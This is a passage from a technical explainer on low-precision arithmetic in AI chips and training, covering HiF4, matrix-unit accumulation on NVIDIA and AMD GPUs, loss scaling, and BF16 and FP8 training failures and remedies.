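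HiF8 suits gradients better than the weights of a trained model. It has only one or two significand bits in the range where most of Qwen3-8B's weights lie. Zhao and colleagues, also at Huawei, found that it stored these weights less accurately than E4M3. When they added a scale factor for each channel of the weight matrix, it was about as accurate as MXFP8.

At 4 bits, Huawei does use blocks. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference*, define HiF4 with blocks of 64 numbers and three levels of scaling. The whole block shares an 8-bit scale in E6M2. Each group of eight numbers has one extra bit that can double its scale, and each group of four has another. The value of an element is

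`E6M2 scale × 2^(bit for the eight + bit for the four) × element`

The elements are E1M2 numbers, with magnitudes from 0 to 1.75 in steps of 0.25. The scales take up 8 + 8 + 16 = 32 bits, or half a bit per number, so HiF4 needs 4.5 bits per value, the same as NVFP4. This kind of one-bit exponent comes from MX4, an earlier format from Microsoft and Meta. MX4 had blocks of 16, and its scales took up so many bits that only three were left for each element.

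Within a block, the largest HiF4 magnitude is 28 times the smallest nonzero one, compared with 12 times in NVFP4. If 13, 10, 5 and 0.4 form one group of four and no other number in the block is larger, the block scale is 1.75 and both extra bits are 1. The group's combined scale is therefore 7, and HiF4 stores the numbers as 12.25, 10.5, 5.25 and 0, so the 0.4 is lost here too. If the 0.4 were instead in a different group of eight with no larger numbers, that group's extra bits would be 0 and HiF4 would store it as 0.4375. The extra bits confine some of an outlier's effect to its own group, even though the block is four times as long as NVFP4's.

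HiF4 also uses no tensor scale, because its E6M2 block scale has a much wider range than E4M3. Luo and colleagues tested the formats on the language model Mistral-7B, whose average score on eight benchmarks was 73.5 in BF16, 32.7 in NVFP4 without the tensor scale, 72.1 in NVFP4 with it, and 72.2 in HiF4.

On random numbers from a normal distribution, NVFP4's mean squared error was 1.32 times that of HiF4, and MXFP4's was 1.89 times. Results on real tensors were less consistent. Zhao and colleagues found HiF4 more accurate than NVFP4 for the weights of Qwen3-8B, but less accurate for its activations, where outliers are more common. With weights and activations both in 4 bits and plain rounding, the model's average benchmark score fell by 2.9 percent in NVFP4 and 3.5 percent in HiF4. On Huawei's own openPangu-7B, it fell by 5.7 percent in NVFP4 and 3.0 percent in HiF4.

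All of these HiF4 results come from simulations by Huawei, in which software rounded numbers to 4-bit values and then calculated in a higher precision. According to Taghian and colleagues, no Ascend chip can yet calculate directly in HiF4 or MXFP4.

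## How matrix units add up products

The matrix unit multiplies the low-precision inputs and adds up the products. On one generation of NVIDIA chips, the FP8 matrix unit adds with 14 bits of precision instead of FP32's 24. Vendors and researchers often describe matrix units as multiplying in low precision and accumulating in FP32, which is only roughly true.

NVIDIA calls its matrix units tensor cores, and AMD calls them matrix cores. In one step, a unit calculates each entry of the result as

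`d = c + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ`

where c is the running total so far and k is a small fixed number, between 4 and 32 on NVIDIA's chips for inputs of 8 to 16 bits. The accumulator holds the running total. For a dot product of 4,096 entries, a unit that adds 32 products at a time goes through 128 steps, and the d of each step becomes the c of the next.

### One step of the addition

On most recent chips, a step works like this:

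1. The unit multiplies each pair of inputs exactly. Two 4-bit significands give a product of at most 8 bits, so nothing is lost here.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and the running total.
3. It shifts every other significand to the right until all of them line up with the largest.
4. It drops all bits beyond a fixed number of places after the binary point. The places it keeps are the fractional bits.
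5. It adds the aligned numbers as if they were whole numbers, with a few spare bits at the top for carries.
6. It normalises the sum, which means shifting it so that it starts with a single 1 before the point, and rounds it once to the output format.

A decimal version of the unit might keep three places during the addition and two in the result. Suppose the running total is 4.21 and the products are 0.0358, 0.0127 and 0.0009. Alignment cuts the products to three places, so the unit adds 4.210, 0.035, 0.012 and 0.000 to get 4.257. It then truncates this to 4.25, while the true sum is 4.2594.

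Arithmetic under the IEEE 754 standard would normalise and round after every addition. Khattak and Mikaitis explain that the circuits for this are relatively expensive and may not be justified for AI workloads, which tend to tolerate rounding errors. NVIDIA's matrix units for 64-bit numbers do follow the standard, adding one product at a time. The standard does not specify how to compute a whole dot product, so chip designers can choose how many products to add per step, how many fractional bits to keep and how to round.

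### How researchers worked out the details

According to *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), no public document specifies the exact arithmetic of NVIDIA's or AMD's matrix units. NVIDIA's manual for its low-level GPU instructions, *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 8.8*, gives the operation on Blackwell chips as D = A*B+D and lists the input formats and the on-chip memory where each matrix must be. NVIDIA's documentation for older chips, quoted in *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* (Fasi, Higham and colleagues, 2021), specifies "at least single precision" (FP32) but not the order of addition, the rounding or the handling of subnormal numbers.

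The size of an accumulator's storage does not show how precisely it adds. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) describes a dedicated memory on Blackwell chips that holds the running totals in 32-bit cells, but a 32-bit cell can also hold the result of a 14-bit addition.

Khattak and Mikaitis therefore treated the chips as black boxes. They started with test vectors, inputs designed so that the output depends on one detail of the hardware. To count the fractional bits, they set one product to 1, two others to the same small power of two, and the rest to zero. On the FP8 units of the L40S, a GPU from NVIDIA's Ada generation, two products of 2⁻¹³ raised the result to 1 + 2⁻¹², while smaller ones left it at 1. The last bit the unit keeps is therefore 2⁻¹³. Moving one of the small products along the list shows where each step ends, because the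 two can only change the result if they are added in the same step. The pair's earlier paper, *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025), presents general versions of such tests for different chips.

Test vectors can only detect behaviour that someone has thought of testing. Khattak and Mikaitis therefore turned their findings into software models and compared these with the real chips on up to ten million random inputs per test, with 100 million in one BF16 test. They examined the mismatches, corrected the model and repeated the comparison. (Trying every input is impossible, since two lists of sixteen 8-bit numbers have about 10⁷⁷ combinations.)

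Before this second stage, their model, based on test vectors alone, gave a different result from the V100 for 22.5 percent of random FP16 inputs. Their reconstruction of a 2019 model by other researchers differed for 55.4 percent. After the second stage, the final models matched all eleven GPUs bit for bit in every test.

Xie and colleagues at Microsoft Research built their own models of eight NVIDIA and two AMD architectures and validated each instruction with more than a million sets of random matrices. They also found that FP8 accumulation precision is low on Hopper and Ada and higher on Blackwell, so the main result does not depend on one group's method. Neither project tested Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips.

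In *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025), Valpey, Li and colleagues dispute earlier reports that NVIDIA's older chips round toward zero when they accumulate. Their claim may be compatible with the truncation in Khattak and Mikaitis's models, because dropping bits from each term before the addition differs from rounding the exact sum toward zero.

### Four generations of NVIDIA chips

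The table gives Khattak and Mikaitis's results for NVIDIA's main data centre GPUs with FP32 output.

| GPU (generation) | Inputs | Products added at once | Fractional bits kept | Final rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (Volta) | FP16 | 4 | 23 | Truncation |
| A100 (Ampere) | FP16, BF16 | 8 | 24 | Truncation |
| H100 (Hopper) | FP16, BF16 | 16 | 25 | Truncation |
| H100 (Hopper) | FP8 | 32 | **13** | Truncation |
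| B200 (Blackwell) | FP16, BF16 | 16 | 25 | Truncation |
| B200 (Blackwell) | FP8 | 32 | **25** | Truncation |

FP32 stores 23 fractional bits. With 16-bit inputs, the newer chips keep one or two more than that during the addition. With FP8 inputs, Hopper keeps ten fewer than FP32, and its last bit is worth 4,096 times as much as Blackwell's.

The 13-bit limit applies to Hopper's native FP8 instruction. Hopper also accepts FP8 inputs through an older instruction, which converts them to FP16 and uses the 16-bit matrix units with their 25 fractional bits. This avoids the 13-bit limit but presumably gives up the speed advantage of FP8 arithmetic.

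### A running total that stops growing

Suppose the running total is 1 and the program adds 4,096 products, each equal to 2⁻⁷ × 2⁻⁷ = 2⁻¹⁴. The exact result is 1 + 4096/16384 = 1.25.

On Hopper's native FP8 path, the running total has the largest exponent in the first step. The unit keeps bits only down to 2⁻¹³, so it drops all 32 products before adding anything. The other 127 steps do the same, so the final result is 1. Blackwell keeps bits down to 2⁻²⁵ and returns 1.25.

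This is stagnation, which can begin here at a ratio of about 1 to 16,000, compared with about 1 to 17 million in FP32. Products closer in size to the largest lose only some of their bits. The product of two normal E4M3 numbers has up to six bits after the binary point, so on Hopper it can lose bits once its exponent is more than seven below the largest. The unit truncates these terms, which biases the sum if most of them have the same sign.

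Hopper sums the same 4,096 products to exactly 0.25 if the running total starts at zero, because the total stays small enough for the unit to keep every product. The error depends on the size of the total when a product is added, so one way to reduce it is to start new totals often.

### How DeepSeek-V3 worked around the limit

The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its language model DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 on H800 GPUs, a Hopper variant. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the accumulation precision of the H800's FP8 units at around 14 bits, which agrees with Khattak and Mikaitis's 13 fractional bits plus the leading 1. A later DeepSeek paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), describes the accumulator as a 22-bit register with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 13 significand bits.

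In a preliminary test, DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices with dot products of 4,096 entries and found a maximum relative error of nearly 2 percent. The typical error was smaller, but the problem grows with the length of the dot products, which are long in large models. According to the technical report, a few FP8 training frameworks nevertheless used the limited precision by default.

DeepSeek's remedy is to limit each partial sum in the matrix unit to 128 products, or four matrix instructions. The program then copies the partial sum to FP32 registers on the GPU's ordinary cores, which add it to a total in full FP32 precision, and the matrix unit starts a new partial sum. In the example above, each group of 128 products adds up to 2⁻⁷, and adding 32 of these sums to 1 in FP32 gives 1.25.

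The copying reduces the rate at which a group of threads can issue matrix instructions. On the H800, however, two such groups typically run at once, so one can do its FP32 additions while the other uses the matrix unit. DeepSeek found that 128 was the shortest interval that significantly improved precision without substantial overhead. When a partial sum is copied, the ordinary cores also multiply it by its scale factors, a step that DeepSeek's finer-grained scaling required anyway.

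The remedy is incomplete, because the matrix unit still adds each group of 128 products with 13 fractional bits. DeepSeek called the remedy a compromise forced by a hardware deficiency and complained that data had to move constantly between the matrix units and the ordinary cores. It asked chip makers to support FP32 accumulation or adjustable precision. Blackwell accumulates with 25 fractional bits, which largely removes the need for the extra additions.

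Precise accumulation is also useful outside AI. Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler (2026), in *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, compute 64-bit matrix products from many FP8 or FP4 products of whole numbers. The method requires every sum to be exact. An FP32 accumulator keeps sums exact up to 2²⁴, or about 17 million, while one with 13 fractional bits would do so only up to 16,384. On NVIDIA's B300, the FP4 version ran up to 83 times as fast as the chip's own 64-bit arithmetic.

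### Equal products, different sums

The comparison with random inputs also showed that the result can depend on a product's factors. Both 1.5 × 1.5 and 1 × 2.25 equal 2.25. On the V100, Khattak and Mikaitis added two products, each equal to 2⁻²³, to each of these. With 1.5 × 1.5 the sum was 2.25 + 2⁻²², which is correct, but with 1 × 2.25 it was 2.25.

This happens because the unit aligns products by the sum of their factors' exponents, without normalising them first. The exponent of 1.5 is 0, so the exponent of 1.5 × 1.5 is also 0 and the unit keeps bits down to 2⁻²³. But 2.25 is 1.125 × 2¹, which makes the exponent 1. The last bit kept is then 2⁻²², and the small products are lost. Newer chips treat 16-bit and FP8 products in the same way. Khattak and Mikaitis suggest that the design may be intended to improve accuracy, because the other terms then don't lose a bit to a product like 1.5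 × 1.5.

Fasi and colleagues found that skipping normalisation can also make a sum smaller when one of its terms gets larger. On Hopper's FP8 path, for instance, adding 32 products of 2⁻¹³ to a running total of 2 − 2⁻¹³ gives about 2.004. If the running total is exactly 2, its exponent is one higher, so the unit drops all 32 products and returns 2.

To find out how much the differences between chips matter in a larger calculation, Khattak and Mikaitis simulated multi-word arithmetic, which represents each high-precision number as a sum of several low-precision ones. With FP8 numbers, the H100 and L40S were the least accurate, as expected. The B200 was more accurate, and it improved significantly when the simulation replaced its final truncation with rounding to nearest, so truncation reduces accuracy significantly even with 25 fractional bits.

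When a single FP16 number stood in for each original number, all the chips were about equally accurate, presumably because the error from converting the inputs was larger than the accumulator's error. With two or three FP16 numbers for each original, the V100's error was about a hundredth of the others' for sums of a million products, although it has the fewest fractional bits for FP16. Khattak and Mikaitis suspect that truncation happened to push the newer chips' results further from the true value. Rounding to nearest made the simulated B200 more accurate here too, but they left a full explanation to later work.

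### AMD's three designs

*Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) examines three generations of AMD hardware. AMD changed its method of adding products with each generation, and the table shows how each one adds products of FP16 numbers.

| GPU | Products added at once | Method | Final rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI100 | 4 | Exact sum of the products and the running total | To nearest |
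| MI210, MI250 | 4 | FP32 additions in pairs, each rounded to nearest | To nearest |
| MI300 | 8 | Alignment with 24 fractional bits; running total added afterwards | To nearest |

The MI100 is more accurate than standard IEEE 754 arithmetic because it rounds only once per step and discards nothing before that. The MI210 and MI250 use ordinary FP32 additions but replace subnormal inputs and results with zero. In FP16, this sets every value with a magnitude below about 0.00006 to zero, and many gradients are that small. Xie and colleagues cite earlier research linking this reduced range to worse training results.

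All three AMD designs round the final result to nearest, while NVIDIA's truncate it. Suppose the running total is 1 and the only nonzero product is 0.75 × 2⁻²³. The exact sum lies between the neighbouring FP32 numbers 1 and 1 + 2⁻²³. With 16-bit inputs, the MI300 returns 1 + 2⁻²³, and the H100 and B200 return 1. If a program kept adding the same product, one per step, the NVIDIA total would stay at 1 and the AMD total would grow a third too fast. With varied inputs, only truncation biases the total. In simulated multi-word arithmetic with FP16 and BF16, the three AMD generations had similar errors. The B200's error was consistently larger and grew with the length of the sum, which Khattak and colleagues attribute to truncation.

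However, the MI300 has its own bias, because it rounds the running total down, toward minus infinity, when aligning it with larger products. In one test, adding a product of 1 to a running total of 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵ gave 1, but reversing both signs gave −(1 + 2⁻²³). These errors push both positive and negative sums downward. Xie and colleagues warn that they can be notable under certain conditions. Khattak and colleagues saw little effect in their experiments, because the running total is often larger than the new products. The MI300 then aligns the products and keeps about 31 fractional bits, so the rounding hardly matters. The bias is mainly a risk when the total is small relative to the new products, for example after large positive and negative terms have cancelled.

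For FP8 inputs, the MI300 adds 16 products per step in two groups of eight, one from the odd positions and one from the even positions. It keeps 24 fractional bits, far more than Hopper. Its rounding is less biased than with 16-bit inputs because it drops a running total that is too small to matter instead of rounding it down. The largest value in its version of E4M3 is 240, compared with 448 on the H100, so the two chips also differ in the numbers they can take as inputs.

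Khattak and colleagues point out that software cannot make these matrix units produce matching results, even if a program performs the same steps in the same order on each.

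## Training in 16 and 8 bits

Training repeats the same steps so many times that an error too small to matter once can ruin a run if it recurs in the same direction. FP16's main problem is its narrow range. BF16 has the range of FP32 but rounds more coarsely, and the 8-bit formats have both a narrow range and coarse rounding.

### Gradients that become zero

A gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes zero in FP16. Loss scaling prevents this by multiplying the loss, and therefore every gradient, by a constant such as 65,536. The gradient then becomes 0.00066, well within FP16's normal range. The program later divides it by 65,536 in FP32, which gives 10⁻⁸ again with an error of at most 0.05 percent.

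Narang, Diamos and colleagues proposed the technique in *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) after recording the gradients of several networks. In an object detector called Multibox SSD, most nonzero gradients were small, and much of the upper part of FP16's range went unused. Trained in FP16 without scaling, the detector diverged, meaning that its loss rose instead of falling and the run failed. Scaling by a factor of only 8 prevented this, and the detector scored 77.1 percent, compared with 76.9 percent in FP32. Multiplying by 8 brings gradients between 2⁻²⁷ and 2⁻²⁴ into FP16's range, so training must have depended on these gradients but not on smaller ones. The six image classifiers in the paper needed no scaling.

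The right scaling factor depends on the network. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this with a network in which every first-layer gradient underflowed without scaling, and more than a third still did with a factor of 65,536. A larger factor keeps more gradients from underflowing, but it can push the largest ones past 65,504, where they become infinite and would destroy the weights at the next update.

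Most programs therefore adjust the factor as they go. The algorithm in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.cuda.amp.grad_scaler*, part of a widely used software library for neural networks, has these default settings:

1. Start with a factor of 65,536.
2. Multiply the loss by the factor and run the backward pass.
3. Divide the gradients by the factor and check them for infinities and NaNs.
4. If there are any, skip the weight update and halve the factor.
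5. Otherwise, update the weights. After 2,000 updates in a row without a skip, double the factor.

This keeps the factor close to the largest value that doesn't make the gradients overflow. Skipped updates are common in the first few steps, but should then occur only once every few hundred or few thousand steps. According to the code's documentation, a factor below 1 probably means something is wrong.

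### Updates too small for the weight

A gradient that does not underflow can still be lost to rounding when the weight is updated. Subtracting 0.001 from a BF16 weight of 1.0 leaves the weight unchanged, even though 0.001 is well within BF16's range. FP16 would store the result as 0.99902. Rounding to nearest can discard an update once the weight is 256 times as large as the update in BF16, or 2,048 times as large in FP16.

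Updates this small are normal, because each update is the gradient multiplied by a learning rate, which is often a thousandth or less. When Narang and colleagues trained a Mandarin speech recogniser by updating its FP16 weights directly, it became 80 percent less accurate in relative terms. When they applied the updates to an FP32 copy of the weights, known as the master weights, the result matched FP32 training.

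Storing FP32 master weights alongside the 16-bit copy takes 50% more memory than storing FP32 weights alone. Narang and colleagues still found that mixed precision roughly halved total memory use, because activations took up most of the memory and were now stored in 16 bits. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the FP32 copy matters most in long runs and with small learning rates, while short fine-tuning runs with large learning rates often work in BF16 alone.

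Stochastic rounding is an alternative to master weights. The exact result of the subtraction, 0.999, lies about a quarter of the way from 1.0 to the next lower BF16 number, 0.99609. Stochastic rounding therefore rounds it down to 0.99609 about one time in four and up to 1.0 otherwise, so over many updates the weight changes by the right amount on average. *To FP8 and Back Again* (Lee, Bae and colleagues, 2024) points out that NVIDIA's GPUs had no hardware for stochastic rounding at the time, and that doing it in software took long enough to cancel the gain from lower precision.

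### OPT-175B, BLOOM and the move to BF16

Loss scaling was less dependable for the much larger language models of the early 2020s. Meta trained OPT-175B, which has 175 billion weights, on 992 A100 GPUs. These chips supported BF16, but Meta kept the weights in FP16 and used dynamic loss scaling. Zhang, Roller and colleagues report in *OPT* (2022) that the loss diverged several times during the run. They noticed that the scaling factor tended to fall sharply towards zero around the same time, and that the activations of the last layer spiked.

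A crash like this is what the algorithm produces when gradients keep overflowing. It halves the factor again and again, and each halving lets more of the small gradients underflow. After a divergence, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, at which the factor was still at least 1. They then lowered the learning rate and continued. Resetting the factor by hand helped with some divergences but not all. It is hard to tell from this whether FP16 caused the divergences or whether the falling factor was only a symptom of them. (The 35 manual restarts for which the run is known were due to hardware failures, not rounding.)

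The team behind BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion weights, had similar trouble but changed the format. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that earlier experiments with 104 billion weights diverged irreversibly on V100 GPUs, which do not support BF16. The team suspected overflow in FP16. They trained the final model on A100s in BF16, keeping FP32 for sensitive steps such as adding up gradients, and the instability disappeared. This was not a controlled comparison, because the chips and model size also changed. But other teams also found FP16 much less stable than BF16 for large language models, even with loss scaling, and BF16 became the standard. Researchers have since found a new use for FP16 in reinforcement learning.

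### Divergence in BF16

BF16 training can fail too. Lee and colleagues trained the small language model GPT-2 with the open-source program nanoGPT. They made 188 runs in BF16 that differed only in their random seed and stopped each at 5 percent of its full length. By then, 18 had diverged, while none of 70 runs in TF32 had. If TF32 runs failed as often as BF16 runs, the chance of no failures in 70 would be less than 0.1 percent. TF32 has the same range as BF16 and three more significand bits, so the failures must have come from BF16's coarser rounding.

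For more than two years, nanoGPT users had reported that GPT-2 training in BF16 could suddenly collapse after several thousand steps. This happened with flash attention, a fast and widely used way to compute attention, but not with the standard method. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced one such collapse to a rounding bias in a single matrix multiplication.

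Attention is the part of a language model in which each token draws on information from other tokens. The model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called its query, key and value. For one token, the calculation then goes as follows:

1. Take the dot product of the token's query with each key. The results are the scores.
2. Subtract the largest score from all the scores and take the exponential of each. This gives attention weights between 0 and 1, and the weight for the largest score is e⁰ = 1.
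3. Multiply each value by its attention weight and add up the results.
4. Divide by the sum of the attention weights. The result is the token's output.

Flash attention does this block by block, so the chip never has to store the full table of scores. The failure also occurred when Qiu and Yao processed everything in one block, so splitting the work into blocks did not cause it.

### How rounding to nearest became biased

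The error arises in step 3, where the chip adds up the products in FP32 and then rounds the sum to BF16. It starts when two or more scores tie for the largest. Their attention weights are then all exactly 1, so their values enter the sum unchanged, as BF16 numbers. In the failing model, the values in certain positions of the list were also nearly all negative.

In Qiu and Yao's example, two such values add up to −4.703125. BF16 numbers between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart, and this sum lies exactly halfway between −4.6875 and −4.71875. A tie can round in either direction, depending on the last bit, but the rest of the sum adds about −0.0009, which puts the total just past the halfway point. The total therefore always rounds to the more negative neighbour, here with an error of −0.0148.

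If the two values had instead added up to a number that BF16 can represent, rounding would only have removed the small remainder, an error of about +0.0009. This is too small to offset the large errors, which are all negative, so the output is too negative on average. Rounding to nearest is unbiased when the dropped bits are more or less random, but here they followed a pattern.

A small bias in the output would probably have done little harm if flash attention did not use the output again in the backward pass. For each token, the program multiplies the output by its gradient, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a number called δ. In the positions where the output was too negative, its gradient was usually negative too. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so δ came out too large. Qiu and Yao derive what this does to the gradient of the query weights, the matrix that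 produces the queries:

`exact gradient − BF16 gradient ≈ α × Σ (error in δ) × R`

The sum runs over all tokens, α is a constant, and R is a matrix that depends on the token's input and the keys. R was nearly the same across tokens and training steps. If it had varied randomly from token to token, the errors would have largely cancelled. Between steps 6,580 and 6,680, shortly before the collapse, the summed error in δ was consistently positive, so each step pushed the weights further in the same direction. The weights grew abnormally large along this direction, the activations grew with them, and the loss exploded.

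Qiu and Yao established this chain by repeating the failing run with identical data and replacing one part of the calculation at a time with a more precise version. Each of three changes prevented the collapse on its own: using standard attention in only the second of the twelve layers, computing the output in FP32 for six of the attention heads (the parallel copies of the attention calculation), and computing only the sum in step 3 in FP32.

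The fix keeps BF16 but changes step 2 when scores tie for the largest. If the largest score m is positive, the program subtracts 2m instead of m, and if it is negative, the program subtracts nothing. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, because step 4 cancels any constant subtracted from all the scores. But every attention weight is now below 1, so the products no longer have the regular bit pattern that caused the bias. Subtracting a small fixed constant would not have worked because it creates a new systematic error.

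With this change, GPT-2 trained stably for 600,000 steps with each of two optimizers (the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates). A larger version trained stably for 100,000 steps. The findings also held on a consumer NVIDIA GPU and on Huawei's Ascend 910B. But Qiu and Yao studied one failure in a small, old model, and other collapses in BF16 may have different causes.

### Scaling tensors for FP8

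FP8 training needs scale factors because E4M3 covers such a small range. With just-in-time scaling, the program reads the whole tensor to find the largest entry, which sets the scale factor, and then reads it again to convert it. Delayed scaling saves one of these passes by using the largest entries from recent training steps instead.

Delayed scaling works as long as the numbers change slowly. If the largest recent entry was 100, the program multiplies the tensor by 4.48 to bring that entry up to E4M3's maximum of 448. An outlier of 1,000 would then scale to 4,480, which the program would clamp to 448, in effect storing the outlier as 100. Just-in-time scaling would store the 1,000 correctly, but its smaller factor of 0.448 would make entries up to about 0.002 underflow, compared with 0.0002 before.

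*μnit Scaling* (2025) proposes a model design with fixed scale factors, so the program doesn't have to measure anything to set them. Training was 25 to 33 percent faster than in BF16, and 1 to 6 percent faster than FP8 training with NVIDIA's Transformer Engine software. Models with 1 to 13 billion weights maintained their quality, while the standard 13-billion-weight model used for comparison failed to converge properly in FP8.

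FP8 training is always mixed precision. A language model consists of dozens of similar blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Typical recipes use FP8 for multiplications with the weight matrices in these blocks, which take most of the computing time. They keep the rest of the attention calculation, the model's input and output layers, and the master weights in 16 or 32 bits. Meta and NVIDIA, which trained their Llama 4 and Nemotron-H models with one scale per tensor, also kept a few entire blocks in higher precision.

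The output layer appears to be especially sensitive. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 with MS-AMP, another FP8 package, and its loss stayed above that of a BF16 run even after six times as many steps. The gap was much larger when they also converted the output layer. A small Llama model trained on cleaner text showed no such gap. Lee and colleagues argue that FP8 saves money only if it doesn't require extra steps or restarts, which faster matrix multiplication alone cannot guarantee.

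### DeepSeek-V3's finer scales

DeepSeek-V3 used many scale factors per tensor, one for each group of 128 activations and one for each 128-by-128 block of weights. An outlier among the activations can therefore degrade at most 127 other values. Numbers also vary less within such a small group than across a whole tensor, so DeepSeek could use E4M3 for gradients as well and gain a significand bit over E5M2. Lee and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had done this. DeepSeek also regularly transferred partial sums to FP32 to compensate for Hopper's imprecise accumulator.

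DeepSeek tested the recipe on two smaller models before the main run. According to its technical report, their training loss differed by less than 0.25 percent from that of the same runs in BF16. DeepSeek did not train the full model in BF16 for comparison, since a second run would have used the compute that the recipe was meant to save.

DeepSeek had to write special kernels for this. Lee and colleagues infer that earlier FP8 methods had not been stable enough to be worthwhile. This evidence is indirect, but two long training runs that used one scale per tensor did have serious problems.

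### Outliers after 200 billion tokens

In *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs* (2024), Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 in FP8 on Intel's Gaudi2 accelerators, using delayed scaling. The FP8 run's loss stayed close to the BF16 run's for about 200 billion tokens, then diverged. Earlier studies of FP8 had stopped at 100 billion tokens, too soon to see the divergence.

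The cause was SwiGLU, an activation function in the feed-forward part of most recent language models. For an input list x, one SwiGLU unit computes

`(x · w₁) × (x · w₂) × σ(x · w₂)`

where w₁ and w₂ are two lists of weights and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the two dot products are both 10, the output is about 100, and doubling the input raises it to about 400. Most other activation functions at most double when the input doubles. The quadratic growth is harmless while w₁ and w₂ point in different directions, because the two dot products are then seldom large at the same time.

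During long training runs, however, w₁ and w₂ can align. Fishman and colleagues explain this with the usual penalty on large weights. Training settles where the pull of this penalty balances the pull of the loss. For units with large inputs, σ is nearly constant, and the two conditions for balance reduce to

`w₁ = A w₂ and w₂ = A w₁`

with the same symmetric matrix A in both. From this they conclude that w₁ must equal either w₂ or −w₂. The proof overlooks one case, because if A has both 1 and −1 as eigenvalues, w₁ and w₂ can still point in different directions. But the measurements agree with the conclusion. In a unit that produced outliers, the correlation between w₁ and w₂ was low at first and rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion tokens, just as the FP8 run began to fail.

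Fishman and colleagues confirmed the source by leaving only SwiGLU's output in BF16, which prevented the divergence. The matrix multiplication that follows then loses the speed of FP8, so they also developed Smooth-SwiGLU. It scales each unit's output by its own factor before converting it to FP8, and divides the factor out after the multiplication. The function stays the same, and in a finished model the factors can become part of the weights without adding computation.

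With Smooth-SwiGLU, the model trained on up to 2 trillion tokens without diverging. Its accuracy on the HellaSwag benchmark was 68.4 percent, compared with 68.3 percent in BF16, and training was up to 34 percent faster.

The same run stored the Adam optimizer's data in FP8. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient. Together they take up eight bytes per weight in FP32 and two in FP8. E4M3 was good enough for the first average, but the second needed the wider range of E5M2. Adam divides by the square root of the second average, so its smallest entries have the largest effect on the update and must not underflow.

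Late failures also occurred without delayed scaling. The developers of Apertus, an open model with 8 billion weights, switched from BF16 to FP8 with just-in-time scaling after about 8 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (2025) reports that training sped up by 26 percent and the loss rose by only about 0.01. The run was stable for another 300 billion tokens, but then the loss rose more sharply, so the team went back to the point before the switch and finished without FP8. In later work, the team reordered the model's normalisation steps, which greatly reduced the outliers and made FP8 training more stable.

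SwiGLU is one of several sources of outliers. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) cites research that found the same amplification in similar activation functions and in models that normalise activations at the start of each block, as most models do. *PowLU* (2026) proposes replacing SwiGLU with a function that grows more slowly for large inputs, and reports competitive results in models with up to 124 billion weights.

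A short trial can therefore miss the failure it is meant to detect. The same is true in 4 bits. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of training recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

### Layer normalisation and shared scales

In a block-scaled format such as MXFP8, an outlier affects only the 31 other numbers in its block. This should make training more stable, but Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, found frequent failures. They trained nearly a thousand language models with 20 million to 1.7 billion weights, simulating the MX formats in software. The BF16 runs were all stable. In the 8-bit and 6-bit MX formats, some of the larger and longer runs diverged and never recovered. (Su and colleagues also cite Lee's group for a 10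 percent failure rate in FP8, but those runs were in BF16.)

The gradients had been growing for some time before the loss jumped, which suggested a systematic error. To measure it, Su and colleagues trained a much smaller network twice from the same starting point, in FP32 and in MXFP8, and compared the gradients. The error shrank at first and then grew. Training tended to break down once the error was about twice as large as the gradient, and by then the direction of the MXFP8 gradient was almost unrelated to that of the FP32 gradient.

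They traced much of the error to layer normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size and then multiplies each by a learned weight. These weights tend to stay close together, as in one of the paper's examples, a block that contains 0.897, 0.896, 0.884, 0.885 and 0.904. Under the MX standard's rule the block's scale is 2⁻⁹, and dividing by it gives numbers between 452 and 463. The largest E4M3 value is 448, so the conversion clamps all five weights to 448 × 2⁻⁹ = 0.875, which makes them all too small and erases the differences between them.

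Clamping, which Su and colleagues blame, makes no difference in this block. With a scale of 2⁻⁸ the quotients lie between 226 and 231, so none are clamped, but they all round to 224, which again gives 0.875. The weights are closer together than neighbouring E4M3 numbers. Clamping adds error when the weights are closer to 1. A weight of 0.98 becomes 0.875 with the first scale and 1 with the second, an error of 11 percent instead of 2. The rounding that remains without clamping may be why training still failed when Su and colleagues doubled the scale of the affected blocks.

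In the small network that diverged at about step 5,090, switching to FP32 at step 4,500 prevented the failure, as did running the backward pass in higher precision from that step on. Exempting only the layer-normalisation weights from MXFP8 delayed the failure but did not prevent it, so these weights cannot be the only cause. About 1 percent of the activations were also being clamped. No change tried at step 5,080 prevented the divergence.

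Two remedies kept the language models stable as well. One kept activations and layer normalisation in BF16, and the other used MXFP8 only in the forward pass. With E4M3, both brought the validation loss (measured on text not used in training) to within 0.005 of the BF16 models' loss of about 0.7. But both presumably give up most of the speed gained from 8-bit arithmetic. The first leaves activations in 16 bits, and the matrix unit needs 8-bit numbers on both sides of a multiplication to run at its 8-bit rate. The second excludes the backward pass, which contains two thirds of the matrix multiplications in training.

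### NVIDIA's recipe for MXFP8

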